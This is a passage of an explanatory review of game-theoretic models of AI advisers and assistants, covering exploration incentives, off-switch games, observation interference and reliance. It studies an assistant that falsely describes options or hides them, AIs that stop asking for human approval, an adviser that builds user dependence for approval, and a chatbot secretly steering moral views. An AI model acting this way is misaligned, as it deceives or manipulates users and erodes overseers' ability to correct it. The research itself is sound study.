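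One of Chakarov and colleagues' schemes is harder to defend. Option 1 always pays 0.5 and option 2 pays anything from 0 to 1, so the first person may take either. If she takes option 2, the adviser tells the second person what it paid. If she takes option 1, the adviser sends a random number between 0.5 and 1. When the second person receives a number in that range, she can't tell whether it is real or random, but option 2 is at least as good a bet as option 1, so she tries it. She knows the adviser's rule, so in a strict sense nobody has deceived her, but the scheme works only because an invented number looks like a result. Biechy and colleagues' advice never to fabricate outcomes would rule it out.

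### What people know and believe

An AI's users can often read about other people's experiences elsewhere. Chakarov and colleagues suppose that each person has a one-half chance of seeing all the earlier results, and that the adviser doesn't know who has seen them. If option 1 paid more than 0.4, anyone who has seen the results will refuse option 2, so an adviser that may only make recommendations everyone would follow can never suggest it. An adviser that can accept refusals can keep suggesting option 2 and will soon reach someone who hasn't seen the results. If everyone sees them, no message can persuade anyone to try option 2.

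The adviser in these examples also knows everybody's prior exactly. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) drops this assumption and lets people's priors differ, but assumes that people are slightly unsure of their place in the line. The adviser uses a learning method which guarantees that, over any long enough stretch of rounds, the people who heard a given recommendation would have gained little on average if they had all switched to another option. A person who could be anywhere in that stretch expects roughly this average gain from switching, so following the advice is close to her best choice. With T people, the stretch needs to be somewhat longer than √T. For example, a customer who thinks she is about the 113,495th, give or take 500, is uncertain enough. She must also believe that every option has a real chance of being the best and that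 payoffs change only slowly.

When people don't know their place in line, an adviser can get someone to try option 2 even in the example where this was impossible, in which option 1 pays between 0.5 and 1. Suppose the adviser always has the second person try option 2 and then recommends the better option to everyone else. A person in a line of six who doesn't know her place hears "option 2". If she is second, she loses 0.35 on average by following the advice. If she is one of the four people after that, she hears "option 2" only if it turned out to pay 1. This happens 40 per cent of the time, and following then gains her 0.25 on average. Summed over the four later places, the expected gain is 4 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4, which is more than the 0.35 loss in second place, so she follows. The impossibility result therefore depends on people knowing their exact place in line.

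Getting people to explore can also be slow. In a general method that Slivkins describes, the adviser recommends whatever it wants to test with a small probability, and otherwise recommends what looks best so far. In the first example, his simple guarantee allows experiments in up to 2.7 per cent of rounds, whereas the exact calculation allows them in up to 4/9 of the cases where option 1 looks better. The method works with noisy payoffs and almost any learning algorithm, but the rarer the experiments, the more it slows the algorithm down. Mansour and colleagues warn that the time needed to get started can grow exponentially with the number of options. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) suggests that paying the first people to explore can avoid this in some applications, where regulation and ethics permit it.

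### Finding everything that people will try

With more than two options, it is harder to tell which ones the adviser can get people to try. *Bayesian Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and colleagues, 2016) calls an action explorable in a given state if some incentive-compatible rule recommends it, with positive probability, in some round. Whether an action is explorable can depend on the state. Suppose option 1 pays 0.5 or 1 and option 2 pays 0 or 1, all equally likely. If option 1 pays 0.5, the second person is indifferent and will try option 2 when asked. If option 1 pays 1, she expects to lose by trying option 2, and the adviser can't offset that loss because she gains nothing in the other case.

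Mansour and colleagues find all the explorable actions step by step:

1. Given what the adviser knows so far, it checks for each action whether any incentive-compatible rule would recommend it. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.
2. It averages the rules it has found. A mixture of incentive-compatible rules is itself incentive-compatible, so this gives one rule that recommends every action now within reach.
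3. It applies the rule for long enough to fit in every one of these actions at least once, at randomly chosen times. Each person then faces the same probabilities as under the mixture and has no reason to disobey.
4. It adds the results to what it knows and starts again, until a pass adds nothing new.

The method works because knowing more never shrinks the set of actions an adviser can recommend. This needs a proof even though it sounds obvious, and similar claims elsewhere in game theory have turned out to be false. In the first example, the third person could safely try option 2 after a high r only because the same recommendation might have meant that option 2 had already yielded 1.

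Once the search is over, the adviser uses the best incentive-compatible rule given what it has learned. If payoffs are fixed, its regret compared with the best incentive-compatible rule stays below a constant no matter how many people come. If payoffs are noisy, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of people, which is essentially the best any method can do. The benchmark in the noisy case is slightly weaker because it includes only rules under which people strictly prefer to follow the advice. In both cases the constants depend on the prior and can be large.

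These results hold whatever the adviser's goal is. When people choose one at a time and don't affect each other, advice can't make them worse off on average than having none, because they could always ignore it. But the model also covers groups whose choices interact, such as drivers who follow the same navigation app. Mansour and colleagues point out that an adviser with aims other than people's welfare can then leave them worse off than in the worst equilibrium they could have reached without it, even though each driver is right to follow her recommendation.

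### People who want different things

So far, everyone has valued the options in the same way. *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2019) allows people's values to differ and compares three cases. In the public case, the adviser learns a person's values before advising her. In the reported case, it learns them only afterwards, for instance from a survey. In the private case, it never learns them.

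The main example is like a choice between an old restaurant and a new one. Half the diners are vegans and half eat meat. The cooks at both places are either better at vegetables or better at meat, with equal probability.

| Diner | Old, if vegetables are better | New, if vegetables are better | Old, if meat is better | New, if meat is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Meat-eater | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

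Without further information, everyone expects 2.5 from the old restaurant and 2 from the new one, so the first diner goes to the old one. If she scores it 3 and the adviser knows she is a vegan, it can infer that vegetables are better and send later vegans to the new restaurant. If it doesn't know who she is, it learns nothing from the score, because half of all diners give a 3 in either state. It can then never get anyone to try the new restaurant, however many anonymous scores it collects.

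Learning a person's values after advising them is as good as knowing them beforehand, although it takes longer. The adviser guesses what kind of person it is advising, gives advice to suit, and keeps the result only if a survey afterwards shows that the guess was right. People have no reason to lie in the survey, because they have already had their advice and won't be back. The patient who exaggerated her c did have a reason, because her answer would change the advice she got.

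Variety among people helps an adviser that knows their values, because what one kind of person tries can reveal something useful about the options for another. Variety can hurt when the adviser doesn't know people's values. If all the diners were vegans, the first score would have been enough to decide. Immorlica and colleagues prove that total losses stay below a constant when values are public or reported. When values are private, losses grow with the logarithm of the number of people, and the proof assumes people follow advice that may be very slightly against their interest.

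### Someone who is still finding out what she likes

In all these models the adviser sees how well each choice turned out. Often only the person knows that, and she may have to try things to find out what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies an AI that helps such a person. (A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, named after slot machines.) In each round the person suggests an option, the AI decides which option they get, and only she sees the payoff. Because the AI makes the decision, it is not a pure adviser.

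If a person already knows her values and only occasionally makes mistakes, the AI can easily help her by picking the option she has suggested most often. With two options and a person who suggests the better one 70 per cent of the time, the AI will make at most about 12 mistakes on average, however long they continue.

A person who is still learning needs a different kind of help. Chan and colleagues prove that the AI's share of mistakes can shrink to zero if the person suggests the option with the best average so far more often than any other. The AI must keep forcing trials of every option, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise pick her most frequent suggestion. Without the forced trials, both can permanently abandon an option after an unlucky start, because she stops suggesting it and the AI takes this as her preference.

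The AI can also learn only as much as her suggestions reveal. For the AI to choose the best of N options with an error probability of at most f, her suggestions must carry at least (1−f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which is best. For 16 options and an error rate of 10 per cent, the minimum is 2.6 bits.

This is why a person who does better alone can be harder to help. Take someone who sticks with an option after a success and switches at random after a failure. Alone she does badly, because she never settles on the best option. But each suggestion reveals exactly whether the last payoff was a success, so the AI can do as well as if it saw the payoffs itself. Chan and colleagues trained AIs to help several kinds of simulated people choose among four options over 50 rounds. The table gives the change in the number of successes compared with no help:

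| How she chooses | AI knows how she learns | AI assumes she already knows her values |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats successes, switches after failures | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Usually picks the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Favours options that might be very good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Picks options in proportion to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

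With help, the person who switches after every failure got 3.5 fewer successes than the best option would have given, close to the best learner's shortfall of 3.2 without help. The best learner did slightly worse with help because the AI's training was imperfect; an ideal AI could have copied her choices. An AI that mistook early experiments for settled preferences usually did harm. Every person in the simulations followed a simple fixed rule, so how real people would do is an open question.

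Much of this changes if the AI can only advise. The person who switches after each failure can do so safely when her choice is only a signal that the AI may overrule. If she gets whatever she chooses, signaling this way lowers her actual payoffs. Chan and colleagues also simulated versions in which the AI and the person take turns, or the AI decides when to let her choose. Switching after failures was less useful in these versions, though people whose choices revealed more were still easier to help. In a conversation, she can avoid the problem by saying how much she liked something, and she has no reason to lie to an adviser that shares her goal.

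The limit on what the AI can learn applies to the adviser's recommendations as it did to the AI's picks, except that the human's words now count as evidence along with her choices. The warning about reading early choices as preferences also applies.

An adviser can't force trials as the earlier models do, so it has to persuade the person to make them. But a person who will face the same choice many times has a reason to experiment, which the strangers in those models lacked. Suppose option 1 has paid her 0.75 each time, and option 2 either always pays 1, with probability 0.4, or always pays 0. Trying option 2 once loses her 0.35 on average, and it brings an expected gain of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 in every later round. The trial is worth it if at least four rounds remain after it, and the adviser can then tell her everything it knows, including why it wants her to try.

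## Theory: advisers that share the human's goal but not her knowledge

An adviser that shares a person's goal gains nothing by misleading her, and she has no reason to hide her values from it. They can still do badly if each knows something the other doesn't and can't easily pass it on. For example, the adviser may be unable to explain why an option won't work for her, and she may be able to show it what she wants only by choosing among the options it gives her.

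Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study this situation in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. In these games, the human and the AI each see only part of what is going on. The AI can act on the world as well as talk, so it is an assistant rather than a pure adviser. But in most of the examples below it only chooses what the human sees, which an adviser could also do.

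### Hiding options to show which ones work

Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have the same effects on the world and the same reward but show her more. One view shows more than another if someone who doesn't know the true state could produce the second from the first by deleting or blurring parts of it.

Free information can't hurt a rational person who decides alone, because she can always ignore it, so it seems odd that an AI with her goal would ever interfere with what she observes. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant doesn't need to interfere if it knows nothing that the human couldn't work out from her own observations. In one example, the assistant installs software on a remote machine that keeps no log by default, and the installation fails half the time. The human can then run an experiment that earns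 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, she would lose 0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. With a log, she runs it only after a successful installation and earns 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns the log on, even though this reveals its own failures.

The result changes when the assistant has private information. Suppose the human asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics processors. Of the ten versions, only some are available, and only some are compatible with her other software. The assistant knows which are compatible, but it can only remove versions from the list. It has 1,024 ways to edit the list, and all but one interfere with her observations.

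The assistant's best policy is to remove every incompatible version from the list, so that any version she then picks will work. If the assistant left the list alone, she would have to guess among the available versions. When every combination with at least one usable version is equally likely, as in the formal example, her guess would succeed about 53 per cent of the time.

Each deletion leaves her with less information if she doesn't know why the assistant made it. But if she knows the assistant's rule, she can learn from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which the full list didn't show. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids it in this second sense. They call it interference rather than deception because a person who knows the assistant's rule can still form accurate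 probabilities. Someone who thinks the list is complete will install the right version today, but may wrongly conclude that the others don't exist.

The deletions become unnecessary if the assistant can talk to her. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can report everything it has seen, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions. The human also doesn't need to look for hidden meanings in what she observes, because she can work out for herself what the assistant would have hidden. In the example, the assistant shows her the full list and says which versions are compatible.

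So an adviser that can write ordinary sentences has less reason to filter than a search engine that can only reorder results. But the theorem assumes that messages take no time to read and that the human understands them. Emmons and colleagues expect filtering to matter in practice even when an assistant can send text.

### Misdescribing options to learn her preferences

The second motive for interference comes from what the human knows. In one example, she wants to run a job on one of two computers. Each has either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs come from either Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about the type of processor and a little about the brand. The assistant knows neither preference, but it will later have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her.

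Suppose both machines on offer today have CPUs. If the assistant describes them correctly, the human picks her favourite brand, and the assistant learns nothing about whether she prefers CPUs or GPUs, which matters later. If it falsely describes one as a GPU machine, her choice reveals which type she prefers, although she may get the wrong brand today.

In the formal version, the right brand is worth 1 today and the right type is worth 10 later. If the assistant initially considers each preference equally likely, the average payoffs are as follows:

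| What happens when both machines have CPUs | Today | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct description, she picks her favourite brand | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| False description, she picks her favourite type | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Correct description, she uses her choice as a code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Correct description, and she states which type she prefers | 1 | 10 | 11 |

In the third row, she picks the first machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs, whatever their brands. This works as well as the false description, but she and the assistant must have agreed on the code beforehand. Emmons and colleagues consider such an agreement implausible and focus on people who act naively, meaning that when a choice doesn't affect what happens next in the world, they choose what is best for them at that moment.

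They prove that in some games every optimal pair of policies requires either a human who doesn't act naively or an assistant that interferes. This remains true even if the assistant can send the human any message. It could tell her everything about the two machines and explain that it wants to know which type she prefers, but if she can only reply by picking a machine, a naive person will still pick her favourite brand. Letting the assistant tell her more doesn't help, because the information it needs is in her head.

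If the channels in *both* directions are wide enough, there is an optimal pair of policies in which she acts naively, taking what she sees at face value, and the assistant never interferes. In the fourth row, for example, she gets the brand she likes and says one word about the type.

One-way advice is therefore not enough for learning values. An adviser that sees only what people choose can still learn from them, as the treatment patients showed, but it may have to make their choices worse to learn. In this example, a single bit from the human to the adviser is worth 5. The false description recovers only 4.5 of that, and only if she doesn't find out for herself what the machines are.

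However, an adviser can't ask about everything. Emmons and colleagues have in mind assistants that make many decisions for someone, and answering a question before each one would be a burden. Their theorem assumes that replying takes the human no effort. If it did, she would have to weigh that effort against the value of a better decision later.

### Simplifying a choice for someone who makes mistakes

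An assistant may also withhold information because the human would use it badly. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model of error, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its expected value. With two options, she picks the better one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in value)),

where β measures how accurate she is.

In one example, the human must run a command with one of two settings. The wrong setting is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual gives the right setting and its value. A short summary gives only the right setting, so she values it at 4, the average of 1 and 7.

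At β = 1, someone who has read the summary picks the right setting 98.2 per cent of the time and earns 3.93 on average. Someone who has read the manual is almost never wrong when the right setting is worth 7, but is wrong 27 per cent of the time when it is worth 1, and earns 3.86 on average. An assistant that shares the human's goal should therefore give her the summary.

The difference is small, and it depends on the model of error. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual is easier to misread, but the manual's length doesn't appear in the calculation. She makes more mistakes after reading it only because she sometimes learns from it that little is at stake. The summary's advantage also reverses for very inaccurate people. At β = 0.1 the manual yields 2.60 and the summary 2.39, because knowing that 7 is at stake makes her much more careful. So an adviser shouldn't always tell people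 less the worse they are at deciding. Neither side has private information in this example, so better channels wouldn't remove the motive to tell her less.

### Choosing among five products

Emmons and colleagues combined private information and human error in a simulation. Each of five products has two scores drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees the first score of every product, and the assistant sees the second score of some of them. The assistant can only hide products. It hides a fixed number, those with the lowest second scores, counting any score it hasn't seen as 0.5. The human then chooses from the rest by the first scores alone, with errors that depend on β.

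They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. The assistant saw between none and all five of the second scores, it hid between none and four products, and β ranged from 0.01 to 100. For people who never make mistakes and people who choose at random, one can work out the average payoffs exactly:

| Products hidden | No mistakes, AI sees 0 scores | No mistakes, AI sees 2 | No mistakes, AI sees 5 | Random choice, AI sees 2 |
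|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.21 |

The simulation showed the same pattern. An assistant that sees no scores should hide nothing. The more scores it sees, the more products it should hide, up to a point, because hiding a product also wastes what the human knows about it. If she chooses almost at random, the assistant should hide four of the five products even when it knows less than she does, which gives it as much control over the outcome as an AI that makes the choice itself.

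Hiding products still works less well than stating the scores. If the assistant saw all five second scores and could state them, someone who added them up correctly would earn 1.48 on average, compared with 1.42 under the best hiding policy.

### When an AI should ask before it acts

When an AI can only give advice, the human always makes the final decision. An AI that can also act has to decide when to leave the decision to her, and comparing the two shows what is lost by limiting an AI to advice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a simple model of this choice, the off-switch game, in 2017. The AI can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait for the human to approve the plan or switch the AI off. If she is rational and knows everything relevant, waiting always serves a shared goal at least as well as the alternatives.

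*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In its main example, she wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is old or new. The AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, which suits the old system, or modern code, which suits the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

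| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. She expects a payoff of −1 with the old system, so she refuses, and a payoff of 2 with the new one, so she approves. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She still refuses when the system is old and approves when it is new. The payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, because the old system now runs the legacy code that suits it. The request for approval now works as a message, since she can infer from it that the code is modern.

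An adviser can't run the code itself. If it can't tell the human which kind of code it has, the best it can do is drop legacy code and ask only about modern code, for an average payoff of 5/4 = 1.25. If it can say "legacy" or "modern", the human approves exactly the right combinations and the average payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The AI that can only advise then does better than the AI that can act but not communicate. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can report everything it has observed, always leaving the decision to the human is optimal. Conversely, if the human can report everything she has observed, the AI never needs to ask for approval.

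### How a few extra words can reduce deference

More communication never lowers the best payoff the two can achieve, because they can ignore any extra messages. But Garber and colleagues show that more communication doesn't always make the AI ask more often.

In the original example, the AI might see any of three things and the human any of four. The version below makes all twelve combinations equally likely and changes two losses from 1 to 0.75. With the original losses, always asking ties with asking less often when two words are available, so the example doesn't fully illustrate the intended result.

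| She sees | AI sees A | AI sees B | AI sees C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −0.75 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −0.75 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without words, the AI should always ask. The human approves only when she sees 4, and the payoffs of the approved combinations add up to 30. If the AI went ahead without asking whenever it saw C, the sum would be 29.5.

With two words, the AI can always ask, using one word for A and the other for "B or C", which brings the sum to 39.25. Or it can use the words for A and B, and go ahead without asking when it sees C. That brings the sum to 39.5, so the best AI stops asking in a third of cases. With a third word, it can ask every time and tell her exactly what it has seen, which raises the sum to 41, the highest possible.

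Confining the AI to advice loses very little here. With two words, the adviser falls short of the assistant by 0.25 out of 39.5, and with three words it matches the assistant. Garber and colleagues also consider how much to trust the payoff. If it leaves out part of what she cares about, going ahead without her approval may be worse than it is in the model, and a small loss may be worth accepting to keep her veto.

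Better information can have the same effect as extra words. In a variant of the file example, the human knows only whether her system is version 1 or version 2, and the best AI always asks. If she can also tell version 1.0 from 1.1, the AI asks about only one of the two kinds of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases occur outside constructed examples. Their model covers a single decision and includes no penalty for using the human's attention.

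The result that information never hurts also assumes that the human understands why the AI is asking. Garber and colleagues give an example in which she doesn't. From detailed evidence, she infers that a plan loses 0.5 on average, so she refuses it, although the AI would have asked only in the half of those cases where the plan gains 2. With vaguer evidence, she can't tell this plan from a safer one and approves both, while the AI screens out the bad cases. Her average payoff is 1/2 with the vaguer evidence and 1/3 with the detailed evidence. The AI could prevent this mistake by telling her that it proposes only plans that have passed its own check.

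### Stating what she wants

So far, the human has sent the AI at most a word or two. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) treat the off-switch game as a signalling game in which she sends a list of comparisons, such as "I prefer a refund today to a replacement next week". Her utility function is her private information, and the AI uses the list to estimate it. The AI then suggests an alternative to what she is doing now, and it can carry out the suggestion, drop it or let her decide.

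Her judgement may be noisy. She compares the options after a random error has shifted the value of each, and the standard deviation of that error is σ. Suppose the AI has read her message and thinks the new option is better by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The expected gain over the status quo is:

| Noise σ | AI carries out the new option | She decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
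| 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

If her judgement is perfect, she adds 0.20 by refusing the option whenever it is worse. At σ = 2, her errors lose more than her knowledge adds. An adviser can only get the value in the last column, whatever the noise, so restricting it to advice lowers the value by 0.09 in the bottom row.

An AI that is certain of the human's values expects no benefit from letting her decide. If it were sure that the new option was better by 0.5, it would expect only 0.32 from letting a person with σ = 1 decide. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an AI without uncertainty never gains by deferring to someone whose judgement is noisy. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy comparisons each, an AI that kept only its best estimate of her utility never deferred, while three that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. If sending messages lowers the payoff, an AI that is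 certain of her values won't defer even to someone who never makes mistakes.

Benavoli and colleagues also state that the human always does best in this game by sending an honest message. The AI maximises her payoff as it understands it, so a false message can only lead it away from what she wants. By contrast, the patient whose adviser earned a fee for every treatment gained by overstating her reluctance.

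Benavoli and colleagues note an exception for noisy choices. Suppose the new option is really better for her, but she knows she will mistakenly favour the old one when she chooses. Her best message, judged by that passing preference, would make the AI think the old option is better. They expect this lie to stop helping her when she and the AI interact repeatedly, but leave the proof to later work. The exception also looks weak for a single decision, because the lie leaves her with the worse option by her real utility.

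A vague statement may be a bigger problem than a noisy one. In the paperclip game from the introduction, the human only slightly prefers paperclips. If she truthfully says only that she prefers them, the robot makes nothing else, and she ends up worse off than if she had falsely claimed no preference. She can avoid this by saying how slight her preference is. Honesty is safer in Benavoli and colleagues' game because an AI that faces a rational human lets her make the final choice.

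Benavoli and colleagues point out that even unlimited comparisons of this kind would reveal only the order in which she ranks the options, not how much better one is than another. They also argue for letting people say that they can't compare two options. Someone who has to choose anyway may answer differently on different days, and an AI will then mistake a real conflict between her values for careless judgement. With this third reply, one comparison can also convey up to 1.58 bits of information instead of 1.

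### Whether language is necessary, and whether it is enough

The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. The theorems above support a weaker claim. In the example of the two computers, the human needed a way to reply, but a button marked "GPU" would have been enough. She would not even have needed the button if she and the assistant had agreed on a code.

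LaCroix's claim is more convincing when nobody knows in advance which questions will matter. If people's values can differ on twenty yes-or-no points, a person has to pick out one of 1,048,576 combinations to convey hers. No designer could provide a button for each combination, but she could describe hers in twenty short sentences, and add a twenty-first point that the designer hadn't thought of. An agreed code could in principle do the same, but a code that lets people combine old signs to say new things is already much like a language.

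Sven Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) gives two reasons why an AI that is uncertain about human preferences might still not defer to people. The AI may not value learning, and even if it does, it may not learn their actual preferences.

The first reason matters because the off-switch results assume an AI that maximises expected utility. Such an AI never expects to lose by getting free information before it decides, but an AI that follows another rule may. Suppose it is equally likely that a new drug is worth 4 to the patient and the old one 0, or that the new one is worth 1 and the old one 6. If the AI asks her which she wants, she gives the right answer nine times out of ten. Asking and following her answer yields 4.55 on average, while recommending a drug without asking yields 2.5 for the new one and 3 for the old one. But an AI that judges each policy by its worst outcome will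 recommend the new drug without asking, because that guarantees at least 1, whereas asking could lead to 0 if she answers wrongly.

The second reason applies even to an AI that asks. It may mistake a patient's doubt that she is ill for a dread of side effects, as in the treatment example. It can check by asking for her reasons, but it still needs a correct model of how her words relate to what she wants, which the honesty result assumes it has. Experiments are needed to determine how closely people's stated preferences match their choices.

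## Theory: repeated advice that changes the human

Most of the models so far let advice change what a person believes, but not how readily she follows it or what she wants. Both can shift when she consults the same adviser every day. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models changes in how readily people follow advice, and leaves changes in their wants for later work. In its example, someone starts asking an assistant for driving directions. It is usually right, so she stops checking. A year later she follows it turn by turn and couldn't find the way alone. She still wants to reach the same places, but her reliance, the share of her behaviour that simply follows the advice, has grown.

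### How reliance grows

Call her reliance e. In each round she does what the adviser recommends with probability e, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance then changes to

next e = (1 − δ)e + η(1 − e).

Here δ is the share of her reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly the adviser's message builds it. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η. The factor 1 − e is how much further her reliance can grow. If e is 0.2, δ is 0.05 and η is 0.1, the next value of e is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.27. An adviser that keeps sending such messages moves her reliance toward η/(η + δ), which is two thirds in this example.

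Whether the adviser does this depends on what it gains. Oberman's adviser gains the user's approval. Approval rises with e because people who rely on an adviser question it less and rate the same answer higher. In each round, the adviser gives either the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance.

In his numerical example, the reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1 now and raises reliance, e, from 0 to 0.01. Each unit of reliance adds one unit of approval and reliance doesn't fade, so the adviser gains 0.01 in every later round. Suppose the adviser gives each round γ times the weight of the one before, where γ is its discount factor and is close to 1 for a patient adviser. The later gains then total 0.01 × γ/(1 − γ). This exceeds the loss of 0.1 when γ/(1 − γ) is above 10, so the message benefits the adviser overall if γ is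 above 10/11, or about 0.909.

With c for the approval lost now and α for the approval that each unit of reliance adds, the general threshold is

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

At γ = 0.95, the first message gains 0.19 and gives up 0.1. Later messages gain less because the human's reliance has less room to grow, and the adviser stops after 64 rounds, when her reliance is about 0.47. At γ = 0.99, it stops when her reliance is about 0.90.

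If 5 per cent of her reliance fades each round, the threshold for γ rises to 0.952, so an adviser with γ = 0.95 no longer builds any. If 10 per cent or more fades, building reliance is not worthwhile for any adviser, however patient.

### Short sessions and caps on reliance

Suppose her reliance resets to zero after every session. With γ = 0.95 and no fading within a session, a reliance-building message in the first of 15 rounds brings later gains of 0.097, just under the 0.1 it loses. In a 16-round session the gains are 0.102, so the best adviser builds reliance in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones.

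Fifteen rounds is not a safe length in general, because if each message built reliance ten times faster (η = 0.1), the switch would come between two and three rounds. The result also assumes that a reset changes the person. Deleting an assistant's memory may not change the person's habit of obeying it, and Oberman notes that a reset does little for a user who arrives already trusting the adviser. A reset also doesn't limit how much reliance can build up within a session.

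A cap instead keeps e below a fixed level from outside the conversation, which limits how much control she can lose from then on. Oberman measures control by what she can still secure for herself whatever the adviser says. In his smallest example, she does a hard task that she values unless she follows advice to do an easier one. With a cap of 0.1, she can always keep at least 90 per cent of the value. His general guarantee is much weaker. At γ = 0.95, a cap of 0.02 still allows a loss of up to 40 per cent, and a cap of 0.05 or more guarantees nothing. The adviser also still has a reason to build reliance up to the cap.

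Checking the adviser once before release does not help. A single message can change the human's behaviour only as much as her current reliance on the adviser allows. A test that compares each message with that limit will therefore pass every message, even as her reliance grows.

Neither caps nor resets undo past steering. Suppose the adviser keeps recommending a step the human can't reverse, such as selling her house, and she follows its advice one time in ten. After 22 rounds, the chance that she still has the house is below 10 per cent, although her reliance never rose. Caps and resets don't restore lost skills either. A driver who has forgotten how to find her way gains little from being free to ignore the directions.

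Oberman's model leaves out a person who uses the advice to work out her own plan. A driver advised to turn might infer that there is traffic ahead and take a route that is neither the recommended one nor the one she had planned. The patient in the treatment example used advice this way, and most of the value of advice comes from this kind of reasoning. In Oberman's model, a person's reliance on advice also doesn't depend on how good the advice is, because he wants guarantees that hold in the worst case.

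Real users probably respond to the quality of the advice. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) models users who learn from experience how accurate the AI is, but who are also inclined to use it unchecked because checking takes effort and they see others accepting its answers. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), recent reviews find no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance over repeated use. Nobody yet knows δ and η for a real assistant, so Oberman's thresholds illustrate a mechanism but don't predict when it will appear.

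### An adviser that people obey learns less about them

Reliance also affects what the adviser can learn about her values. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Oberman's paper. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of people. When they decide for themselves, one kind agrees with a certain recommendation with probability p = 0.9 and the other with p = 0.1. If a share e of choices follows the advice automatically, the adviser sees agreement with probability

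e + (1 − e)p.

At e = 0, half of all choices agree with the advice, so each choice has 1 bit of uncertainty. Of this, 0.47 bits would remain even if the adviser knew which kind of person it was advising. One choice therefore gives the adviser 0.53 bits of information about her values. At e = 0.5, the two kinds of person agree with the advice 95 and 55 per cent of the time, and one choice gives 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17 bits.

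| Reliance e | Agreement if p = 0.9 | Agreement if p = 0.1 | Information per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 | 95% | 55% | 0.17 bits |
| 0.9 | 99% | 91% | 0.03 bits |

The loss occurs because agreements become less informative and refusals become rarer. An agreement means a 90 per cent chance that she is the willing kind when e is 0, but only a 63 per cent chance when e is 0.5. A refusal always means a 90 per cent chance that she is the reluctant kind, because only people who decided for themselves refuse.

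These figures assume that the adviser knows e. If e is 0.5 and the adviser believes it is 0, the adviser will see a reluctant person agree 55 per cent of the time and, over many choices, become certain that she is willing. This happens whenever e is above 4/9, or about 0.44. Oberman's adviser with γ = 0.95 stops at 0.47, just above that threshold. An adviser that sees only a single choice could already confuse a patient's doubt that she is ill with a dread of side effects, and obedience adds a third explanation.

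An adviser trying to learn her values can avoid much of this by asking what she would choose before it recommends anything. This works only if earlier advice has not already shaped her answer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar loop for whole populations, in which language models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them, and then learn the reinforced beliefs. The paper conjectures that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs.

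### When advice changes what she wants

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. Ratings that started high fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on average and were at 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings that started low rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were at 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot didn't change significantly.

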